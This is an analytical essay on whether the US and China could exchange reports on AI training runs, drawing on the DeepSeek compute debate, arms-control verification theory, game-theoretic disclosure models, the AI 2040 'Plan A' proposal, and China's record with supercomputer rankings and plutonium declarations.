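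DeepSeek priced the chip-hours at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million, and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also trained V3 partly on answers from its R1 series of reasoning models, without reporting how much computing that work took. It did not give the start date or location of the run, or the number of chips it had for other purposes.

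Few people outside the field paid attention until R1 and DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025. Many then took the $5.6 million as the price of catching up with American labs. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January, and President Trump called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call for American industry. Two days later Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had got round the export controls to obtain Nvidia's chips, and that this had to end.

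Analysts were less impressed by the headline figure. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that V3 performed close to American models seven to ten months older, and that it cost about as much as one would expect if costs fell fourfold a year. He saw it as new only in that a Chinese company had been first to show the expected saving, and he concluded that export controls should be enforced more strictly.

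The chip-hour figure was public and nobody showed it to be wrong, yet readers' interpretations of it differed by a factor of hundreds, mostly because they disagreed about what it covered. Governments exchanging reports would need to agree beforehand on what each figure covers. Otherwise, a rival's leaders could think an accurate figure for one run covered a whole research programme.

Later statistical work makes DeepSeek look less exceptional. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, across all its models in their data, the company used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, while Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently.

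### What can look like efficiency

Much of Microsoft's apparent efficiency probably comes from other companies' computing. Its phi models are small and trained largely on synthetic data, and a stronger OpenAI model wrote much of that data for phi-4. Phi-4's computing total excludes the computing that went into the stronger model, which makes phi-4 look extremely efficient.

Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", has the same effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with about 3 per cent of the training computing, according to Epoch AI. Suppose the specimen's model learned from a teacher that took 4.9×10^26 FLOP to train. The two runs together used 6×10^26 FLOP, the same amount the rival needed, so the lab's apparent advantage disappears.

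If the teacher came from the same lab, its run should appear in an earlier report, though the rival would have to guess that the two runs were connected. If the teacher belonged to another company, as the US government alleges was the case for several Chinese models, the lab's own reports would not include the computing used to train it. A field stating which existing models a lab used in training would solve the problem, but labs would probably consider that more sensitive than the chip-hours.

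Reinforcement learning also distorts the comparison. OpenAI's o1 answered 77 per cent of the questions on a hard science test, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably based on GPT-4o. The additional training likely took less than a tenth as much computing as GPT-4o's pretraining. This is a real improvement in methods, so effective compute should include it. But if the rival's comparison model had no such training, the 5.5-fold ratio might reflect only a technique that every leading lab now uses, and the rival would learn that its own methods were behind but little about the lab.

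Part of o1's gain came from computing it used after training. Reasoning models produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they usually do better when the chains are longer. A lab can therefore use less computing in training and make up for it by using more for each answer. If the specimen's model took little computing to train but needs ten times as many tokens per question to match the rival's, it takes a lot of computing to run.

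The rival can partly correct for this by giving both models the same budget for each question, since providers charge by the token and usually let customers set how long a model thinks. It has to be careful with published scores, which may come from different settings. Anthropic's capability chart, for instance, used the best internal settings for Claude and publicly available ones for OpenAI's models. Tools such as web search can also raise a score without any extra training.

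Teacher models, synthetic data and long answers all make the reported run look more efficient than it was, so a rival that ignored them would tend to overestimate the lab's lead. Computing wasted on a failed first attempt would have the opposite effect.

### Does it help to know that an advance exists?

Even with a perfectly measured ratio, the rival would learn only the size of the lab's advantage. A ratio of 5.5 could come from a better design, cleaner data or a more stable reinforcement learning method.

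The number could still change what the rival does. Suppose its managers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a fivefold improvement is possible. A search costs 1 unit and would succeed half the time if the improvement is possible, and success would bring a benefit of 8. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 − 1 = −0.2, so they don't search. Once a report convinces them that somebody has achieved the improvement, the expected gain becomes 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3. They have a good reason to move researchers and chips into looking for the method, even though they have learned nothing about it.

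The closest recent parallel is the spread of reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained it, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139, higher than o1-preview's 135 though below the full o1. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so nobody can say how much time the example saved. DeepSeek could also study o1-preview's answers and learn much more from them than from a FLOP figure. The release had already shown that such a model was possible, and a report would have added how much compute it took to train.

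How much this helps a rival depends on where the specimen lab's advantage comes from. Epoch AI thinks better data probably explains most recent progress. A rival that suspects this can spend more on data, as most frontier companies already do, without knowing the lab's recipe. Other advances are of little use to anyone without enough chips. In one set of experiments, replacing an older type of language model with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current ones, cut the computing needed by a factor of 6 for runs of 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 for runs 30 times larger. If the lab's advantage is of this kind, a rival with only enough chips for small runs might find it and see hardly any improvement.

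## When disclosure between rivals helps and when it harms

A government that exchanged training-run reports with a rival would reveal information about its own runs, but the rival's reports would give it some assurance that the rival was keeping its side of an agreement. Political scientists have studied this trade mostly in arms control, where countries have usually rejected it. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

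### The transparency-security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals engage in costly arms races when they should both prefer to settle on the same balance of power with fewer weapons. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. A country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but Coe and Vaynman argue that countries refuse because so much access would be dangerous to them.

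Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. If the monitoring state can catch enough cheating with its own spies and satellites, the two can agree on limits without inspections. Otherwise, the state that might arm has to admit inspectors or report on itself. Monitoring then has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it had learned. They call this tension the transparency-security trade-off. They prove that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

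A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the trade-off can rule out an agreement. Suppose a state would gain 4 units from a secret training run that went unnoticed and lose 6 if its rival detected the run. If the chance of detection is p, the expected gain from cheating is 4(1 − p) − 6p, which falls to zero when p reaches 40 per cent. The rival's satellites and spies provide a 20 per cent chance of detection, so reports and inspections must add at least 20 percentage points to remove the expected gain from cheating.

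Suppose also that every 10 points added by reports and inspections would give the rival information worth 2 units if it broke the agreement, and that keeping the agreement is worth 5 units to it. The rival would then keep the agreement as long as reports and inspections added no more than 25 points, so any total between 40 and 45 per cent would work. If the same inspections revealed 3 units' worth of information for every 10 points, the ceiling would drop to about 37 per cent, and no agreement could work because 40 is needed. Better satellites could make an agreement possible again. If the rival reached 30 per cent by itself, it would need only 10 more points, which would give it 3 units of information, less than the 5 the agreement is worth.

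### Inspectors in Iraq

Coe and Vaynman's most detailed example is Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States had no good way to confirm the suspension, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Only very intrusive inspections could have confirmed that the programmes had stopped.

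While inspectors searched Iraq for weapons, the United States was secretly helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but he also lived there. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, senior officials discussed whether agreeing to inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites like these.

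American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman think that without the trade-off Iraq would have let the inspectors in and there would have been no war. That is a strong claim, because the American government was already trying to remove Saddam. But the same misunderstanding could easily happen with data centres. A government might refuse to report on a cluster because its intelligence service uses it, and a rival might conclude that the government is hiding a forbidden training run there.

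Countries also conceal weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections, because nobody could build one in secret. They never agreed to limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty objected that inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and the First Lord worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". A government whose labs have fewer chips than outsiders believe would have a similar reason to avoid training-run reports.

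### Where computing fits

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology (integration). Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and a given level of access reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

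| | Few uses | Many military and civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Few obstacles (long-range missiles from the 1970s) | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections (warships) |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Intrusive inspections that states can tolerate (nuclear fuel) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970) |

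Negotiations over anti-satellite weapons, which failed three times in about ten years, show how the dead zone works. In 1978 the Soviet Union kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that attempting to do so would require inspections that could reveal too much about other American systems.

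Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and governments will not want to show each other code that they also use elsewhere. Their evidence for the zone is fairly limited, because only five of the technologies fall into it. The only agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has major verification problems.

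A rule about the amount of computing is easier to check than a rule about military AI, because inspectors only have to find large undeclared training runs and don't need to know what a model is for. Daley places computing between biotechnology and missiles in fixed silos, because large training clusters are hard to hide but may mix civilian and military work. That probably puts training runs near warships in Vaynman and Volpe's table, where agreements are possible if inspections reveal little.

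Reinforcement learning uses chips in much the same way as answering customers' queries does, so as labs do more of it, outsiders may find it harder to tell training from ordinary service.

In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree to freeze their missile forces, but in the 1970s they agreed to limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the rockets, since by then military rockets sat in silos and looked quite different from those that launched spacecraft. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make training easier to monitor by requiring companies to do it in separate buildings from their other work.

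For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe propose agreements on behaviour instead of capabilities. Under such agreements, however, a government can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. September's US-China channel for AI incidents is closer to an agreement on behaviour than to an exchange of reports.

### A game between two states

Even if reports revealed an acceptable amount, each government would still have to decide whether to file them. Suppose each of two states gains b from reading the other's reports and loses c by showing its own. b includes early warning, reassurance and any competitive use of the information. c is probably positive for most reports because, as Coe and Vaynman point out, a state will reveal whatever it benefits from revealing, even if no agreement requires it. The table gives the result for one state.

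| | Rival reports | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| State reports | b − c | −c |
| State refuses | b | 0 |

A state that refuses to disclose avoids the loss c, whatever its rival does. So without a way to enforce reciprocity, both states refuse whenever c is positive, even if the benefit b is much larger and both would have gained from an exchange. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory.

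The choice changes if neither state can read the other's report until both have filed. Each then chooses between b − c and 0, so both accept only if b exceeds c for each of them. The next table shows four pairs of states with invented values.

| Pair | State | b | c | Net gain | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals | Either | 3 | 2 | +1 | Yes |
| Unequal progress | Leader | 2 | 3 | −1 | No |
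| | Follower | 4 | 1 | +3 | Yes |
| Unequal visibility | More visible | 3 | 1 | +2 | Yes |
| | Less visible | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | No |
| Leader also more visible | Leader | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
| | Follower | 2 | 1 | +1 | Yes |

A leader refuses because its reports would show the follower how much better its methods are, while the follower's reports contain less that the leader can use. The follower could still get the leader's consent by offering a concession, such as also reporting its smaller runs, if the follower loses less than 3 units from it and the leader gains more than 1.

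A concession can leave both states better off only if the exchange does more than move an advantage from one to the other. Suppose that 3 of the follower's 4 units come at the leader's expense and 1 comes from reassurance, perhaps because the follower cancels a crash programme it doesn't need. Suppose also that 1 of the leader's 2 units comes at the follower's expense and 1 comes from reassurance. The exchange then creates a net gain of 2 units, all from reassurance. Without the reassurance, the gains and losses would cancel out, and no concession could benefit both states. A leader that expected a lasting monopoly might refuse any realistic concession.

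In the third pair, satellites and news stories have already revealed half of what the more visible state's reports contain. This halves both what that state loses by reporting and what its rival gains by reading the reports. The less visible state refuses because it would reveal a lot and learn little. Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in the Cold War, when the United States believed its openness put it at a disadvantage and pushed for inspections, while the more secretive Soviet Union resisted.

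The last pair may be the closest to the United States and China. American labs are generally ahead, and their future construction and computing are somewhat easier to observe. Being ahead makes a state less willing to exchange reports, but being visible makes it more willing, and with these numbers both states accept. The result is fragile, because if satellites and news stories revealed only a quarter of what was in the leader's reports, the leader would lose 2.25 and refuse.

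No court can make two great powers keep such a bargain, but each can stop reporting if the other stops. Suppose one of the equal states skips a quarter while its rival reports. It gains 3 units that quarter and nothing afterwards, while honest reporting brings 1 unit every quarter. It should keep reporting if it expects the exchange to last three or more quarters. The leader in the last pair needs to expect four or more. A government that thinks AI will give it a decisive advantage within the year may not be willing to wait.

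Each side would also need to check the other's reports, which brings back the problem of what inspectors might learn.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

In a race to develop a dangerous technology, information about a rival can leave everybody worse off, although the game treats it as a benefit to whoever receives it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and some maximum. The team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, for example, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

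A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a safe AI, it gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team. At an enmity of 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. The paper compares what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Its formulas give these results for two teams:

| Case | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
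|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability up to 2 | 0% risk | 33% risk | 42% risk |
| Enmity 0.5, capability up to 0.5 | 50% risk | 78% risk | 67% risk |

An exchange of reports would move the teams from the middle column towards the last one. Between bitter enemies this raises the risk, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. In the second case capability varies less, so skipping precautions has more effect on who wins, and most teams become reckless when they know only their own capability. A leader who learns that the rival is well behind can then be more careful.

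Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck affect the result. In their two-state race, a number called decisiveness determines how much a small lead in the score improves the odds of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6, and 99 per cent if it is 50. They find that knowing the rival's capability makes the race riskier only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, the threshold is about 6. Below that, the reduction in risk from discovering a wide gap outweighs the increase from discovering a narrow one.

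Their historical examples include one in which disclosure might have helped and one in which it did harm. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four, so better information might have slowed the American buildup. But the Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, started the space race in 1957, when the Americans were only about four months behind. These examples illustrate the model but do not test it, because nobody can measure how decisive either race was.

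Decisiveness is just as hard to measure for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with technologies whose developers know what extra investment will achieve. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published their results. Once the uncertainty shrank, the race became more intense and more secretive. AI labs can forecast fairly well how much their current methods will improve with more computing power, which suggests a decisive race, but an unexpected new method could make those forecasts wrong.

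These models assume that disclosure reveals capability more clearly than real reports would. Real reports would show how much computing a run used, which would let a rival estimate a lead only roughly. The models also leave out any agreement to limit the race, so they don't account for the value of catching a side that cheats. They are therefore most relevant to a bargain like the one in Daley's reference case, in which both sides declare their runs but neither has to stop. Before signing, neither government could be sure whether the first reports would show a wide or narrow gap.

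### Plan A and its critics

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed getting round this problem by making nearly all research public. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had reached Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its new scenario, *AI 2040*, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

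The proposal goes far beyond training-run reports. According to its supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, companies would do all their training and experiments in special research data centres, where both governments could watch. Other data centres would handle ordinary use of AI and could run only approved models. This separation would make it much easier to tell forbidden training from permitted work. Anyone in the world could see almost all the code, methods and experiments, a policy the plan calls "total research transparency".

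The trained models and some of the training data would stay secret. To make them hard to steal, the research centres would limit their total outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and make a public copy of everything they sent. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days to send, even if nothing else were sent.

The supplement's main reason for so much openness is that governments would regulate better. The only experts with up-to-date knowledge of a company's research usually work for that company. If the evidence were public, competitors and academics could point out mistakes in its safety arguments. Openness would also make cheating riskier, because a company could not predict what thousands of outsiders might look for in its records. It would also remove much of the reason to race. A company that discovered a faster but more dangerous training method would have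 to share it with competitors immediately, so it would gain little by looking for one.

In terms of the two-state game, Plan A tries to make c small by making secret methods less valuable to their owners. The obvious drawback is that hidden projects could copy the methods too. The supplement estimates that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. If researchers worked inside a secure site that released only redacted reports, the figure would be 47 per cent, because they would take ideas home in their heads. Even if nobody could leave, 14 per cent would leak. The supplement calls these very rough guesses and says that its writers are not security experts. Its main remedy is to slow the discovery of new methods, so that there is less to leak.

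The supplement also considers banning large-scale AI research altogether. Governments could enforce a ban by declaring their computing resources and allowing physical inspections, without giving each other digital access to their clusters. A complete ban would require less disclosure than a managed slowdown because inspectors would not have to judge which research was safe.

The plan's figures leave some room for cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a system in which the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were at sites it could audit. If China still had the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated, the other 1.5 per cent would be about 42,000, enough for two runs like the specimen at once. China would probably have many more chips by the time such a system existed.

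A response on the forum LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes more public knowledge of how companies train AI but objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one scene, American regulators want to ban a method that Chinese regulators consider safe, and the two presidents shout at each other until they reach a compromise. The critic doubts that either country would sign an agreement that exposed its research and put its data centres at risk without knowing how such disputes would be settled. Another objection is that governments could use the monitoring equipment to read what citizens and businesses ask their AI systems.

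The same critic thinks China might see no need for the deal. The United States was perhaps eight months ahead in AI, but China led in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries, and its leaders may not believe that a few months' lead in AI could be fatal. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, so the United States might become keener on one if China caught up. The two-state game gives the same result, which implies that whichever country leads would be the one to convince.

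Other objectors want less openness. A commenter in the thread *AI 2040 Plan A* would prefer to keep discoveries inside the labs, because shared ideas speed up the whole field. Plan A instead relies on regulators to slow the field down. If the deal collapsed after a few years of total transparency, both countries would know most of each other's methods when they resumed the race.

### Fear of spying and demands for proof

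Plan A's supporters hope that openness will build on itself, with each side worrying less as it sees more. Daley expects the opposite under a narrower agreement. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides. The other side is then less sure that its rival is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof. That proof requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

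In the earlier numerical example, where workable detection chances ranged from 40 to 45 per cent, this would lower the maximum and raise the minimum. If officials decided that the reports were slightly more revealing than they had thought, at 2.5 units for every 10 points, the maximum would fall to 40 per cent. If legislators then insisted on a 50 per cent chance of catching a secret run, the agreement would be impossible, even though neither country had cheated or changed its plans.

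Daley claims that better monitoring technology can leave less room for agreement. Suppose new AI tools raise what the rival can detect by itself from 20 to 25 per cent but also let it extract twice as much from each report, 4 units for every 10 points instead of 2. The ceiling then drops to 37.5 per cent. The claim depends on the tools being better at extracting secrets than at spotting violations, and nobody has measured either for training-run reports.

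Daley takes the political half of the argument from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept rather than a scientific calculation. Opponents of the ban also pointed out that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about rock and construction. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

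A limit on computing would face similar arguments. Someone can always describe a training run spread over enough small sites to escape notice, and opponents of the agreement can present that possibility as proof that it is worthless. Some of these objections would expose real flaws, and legislators would have trouble telling which.

The cycle can run in reverse, as it did before the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded it could not accept them at its own factories. Later it asked for much less access, which included a sensor at one Soviet plant that would detect banned missiles without revealing the details of others. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments came to see the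 risk as small, though the Americans knew the Soviets could still hide some violations.

Daley wants American and Chinese specialists to jointly test methods for monitoring AI before either government commits to a position, and to measure what each method leaks as well as what it detects. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban, and the later treaty used much of their work.

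## How Washington and Beijing have treated disclosure so far

Neither the United States nor China has said publicly whether it would exchange training-run reports, though people who discuss the idea often assume both would refuse. The best evidence is how each has treated comparable information. China has stopped publishing figures on its fastest supercomputers and its civil plutonium, but it still files several other kinds of report, including some on its chemical industry. American officials distrust China but have offered to exchange notices of serious AI incidents with it. American labs already have to report training compute to the European Union.

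### The supercomputer ranking

The TOP500 list of supercomputers comes out every June and November. To get a machine listed, its owner runs a standard set of calculations and submits the speed, along with details such as the machine's location and number of processors. An entry contains much of what would go in the chips and site fields of a training-run report. China first took the top place in 2010, and its TaihuLight machine led the list in 2016 and 2017.

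China's best new supercomputers then stopped appearing on the Top500 list. Accounts differ on when this happened. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) gives 2017, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* gives about 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) gives 2023. The withdrawal was probably gradual. Chinese institutions held back their most powerful computers first and left ordinary ones on the list for years. Chik's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* (2022) reported that China still had more machines on the list than any other country. Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers* counts 134 Chinese machines in June 2023 and 63 in November 2024. The latest list has 18, against 163 American ones, according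 to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

Fear of sanctions, which Pilz and colleagues also blamed, is the most likely reason for the halt in Chinese submissions to the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. In April 2021 Washington put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, including four national centres, on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them. In *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), the US Department of Commerce accused them of helping to build computers for China's armed forces or weapons programmes. A year later a Chinese scientist involved in the ranking, speaking anonymously, told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions with the United States (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth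 place*). Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has also said that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit.

The Commerce Department did not mention the ranking as a reason for the sanctions, so the researchers may have overestimated the danger of appearing on it. They also kept publishing some of the information elsewhere. Two of the machines missing from the ranking appeared in scientific papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for supercomputing research.

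China returned to the top of the TOP500 list in June 2026. *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (TOP500, 2026) reports that the LineShine machine runs at 2.198 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second) and draws 42.2 MW. It also gives the location, the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, which is one of the four centres that Washington sanctioned in 2021. The entry even includes a kind of utilisation figure, 80 per cent in the test.

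Addison Snell, who runs a research firm that studies supercomputers, told Reuters that the submission surprised him, not the speed. Tom's Hardware suggests two reasons for the submission: LineShine's owners reportedly built it without public money, and it runs on Chinese-designed processors, so Washington has no obvious supply to cut off. The machine was also good publicity. When it kept first place in November, the Communist Party's main newspaper published *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (People's Daily Online, 2026), which celebrated the machine's lead of about 21 per cent over the best American entry.

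The owners still withheld some details, including who designed the processor and which factory made it. One research firm attributes the design to Huawei. Naming the factory could help American officials identify foreign equipment or materials it still depends on.

LineShine also reveals little about China's AI. It came fourth on a test closer to AI work, with 7.92 exaflops. The specimen's 20,000 chips would reach about 14 exaflops at 35 per cent utilisation, though with lower-precision numbers. Most American cloud companies don't submit their AI machines for ranking either. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that if they did, LineShine would not make the top five.

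China's return fits Coe and Vaynman's observation that states disclose what they benefit from disclosing. If training-run reports were voluntary, both governments would probably receive plenty about runs that made their owners look good and little about the ones they were worried about.

### Eight missing plutonium reports

Nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed in the 1990s to publish yearly figures for their civil plutonium. The plutonium comes from used reactor fuel and can also be made into bombs. The countries send their figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, which circulates them.

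The IAEA published China's last declaration of civilian plutonium in October 2017, as *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). China had 40.9 kg at the end of 2016, enough for about five bombs by the agency's usual measure of 8 kg each. By 2 March 2026 China had filed none of the next eight reports, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The United States also missed a year, but its next report included some of the missing figures.

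China now has much more to report. It has built two large breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, on the coast of Fujian province. *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* (Zhang 2026) concludes that the second probably began trial operation this autumn without an official announcement. Thermal images from October fit that conclusion, but both reactors release cooling water at the same place, so the heat cannot show which one is running. Declarations of plutonium stocks over several years would show how much plutonium China was separating from used fuel, but not which reactor was running.

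Nobody outside the Chinese government knows for certain why China stopped declaring its civilian plutonium. One plausible reason is that its stock was growing. China had little to hide when it held 40.9 kg, about 0.01 per cent of the 379 tonnes that the other countries declared for the end of 2024, but a larger stock would tell rivals something about how many warheads it could build. If that was the reason, countries might keep a promise to exchange training-run reports only while their runs were small, and stop reporting once the runs became large enough to worry others.

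The plutonium arrangement also did little to discourage a country from leaving. The other eight countries kept publishing after China stopped, so China could read their figures without providing its own. Withholding each side's reports until both have filed, as in the two-state game, would remove that advantage.

### Transparency on China's terms

China has explained its general position on nuclear transparency at length. In its April 2026 report *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that countries should increase transparency "on an incremental and voluntary basis". The ministry expects countries to disclose different things because their forces and security conditions differ, and it warns that inappropriate transparency can undermine stability.

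Beijing prefers to be open about intentions. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) calls China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first the most practical kind of transparency. A rival can't verify that promise in advance, which is one reason Washington asks for numbers. China does show its weapons selectively. At a parade in September 2025, it displayed land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time, but didn't disclose how many it had.

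This position suits the weaker side. The ministry points out that China's nuclear force is far smaller than the American or Russian one, and calls it unfair and unrealistic to expect China to join their disarmament talks at this stage. Secrecy also protects a smaller force, because an enemy that does not know where all the missiles are cannot be sure of destroying them. Beijing could similarly argue that American AI labs should disclose first because they have far more computing power. The argument that secrecy offers protection is weaker for computing, since a data centre is much easier to find than a mobile missile.

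China's view of verification would also affect how an exchange came about. The ministry wants countries to design verification for each treaty and opposes a universal template. Daley wants specialists to test monitoring methods before either government takes a position. The two approaches are partly compatible, because the ministry also supports an international group of scientists to study how to verify nuclear disarmament.

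### Reports that China still files

Beijing has long accepted some reporting. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China has sent the United Nations data every year since 1988 under the Biological Weapons Convention. China has also placed 30 nuclear facilities, including a uranium enrichment plant, under IAEA safeguards, although as a recognised nuclear power it has no obligation to open any. The safeguards let the agency check how China uses nuclear material at those facilities.

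Chemical plants are probably the best comparison with data centres, because private companies own many of them and have trade secrets to protect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries declare plants that handle certain chemicals and accept international inspectors. In its 2025 arms-control paper, published by China Daily, the Chinese government says it has declared more industrial facilities and received more inspections than any other country. These are the government's own claims, but the international body that carries out the inspections keeps its own records.

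China accepted these inspections even though foreign inspectors could learn something about its industry. The inspections probably do it less harm than training-run reports would, since nobody expects a small lead in making industrial chemicals to decide the balance of power. The rules also apply to nearly every country, and the inspectors work for an international organisation instead of a rival. A two-country exchange with Washington would lack both features.

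Giving notice of a missile launch is closer to declaring a training run in advance. China and Russia agreed in 2009 to tell each other before launching ballistic missiles and space rockets, and in 2020 they extended the agreement for ten years. China also notified the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Governments give these notices so that the other side doesn't mistake a test for an attack, but a notice reveals little about how the missile works.

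The comparison with missile launches is limited because other countries can't see a training run start. They can see a long-range missile in flight anyway, so notifying them gives away only a few days' secrecy. China also has a standing notification agreement only with Russia, a friendly government, and chose to notify Washington of one launch.

Any exchange of training-run reports would also need Beijing's explicit approval, because Chinese data-security and state-secrets laws restrict what companies can send abroad.

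### American objections

American officials mostly worry about losing their lead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President Vance on whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Some advocates of slowing down have the same fear. In a September essay calling for a slowdown, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

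Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the fullest case against any agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that Beijing favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". In their view, American courts and regulators would make companies follow the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China would benefit if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips. They want Washington to deny China chips and other essentials instead of negotiating.

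Their strongest point is that an American lab that filed a false report would have to worry about prosecutors, journalists and employees who might go public, while a Chinese lab that did so on its government's instructions would face much less risk of exposure at home. American reports would therefore be more reliable than Chinese ones, and more useful to the rival government. Satellites and chip records could reduce this difference but would not remove it.

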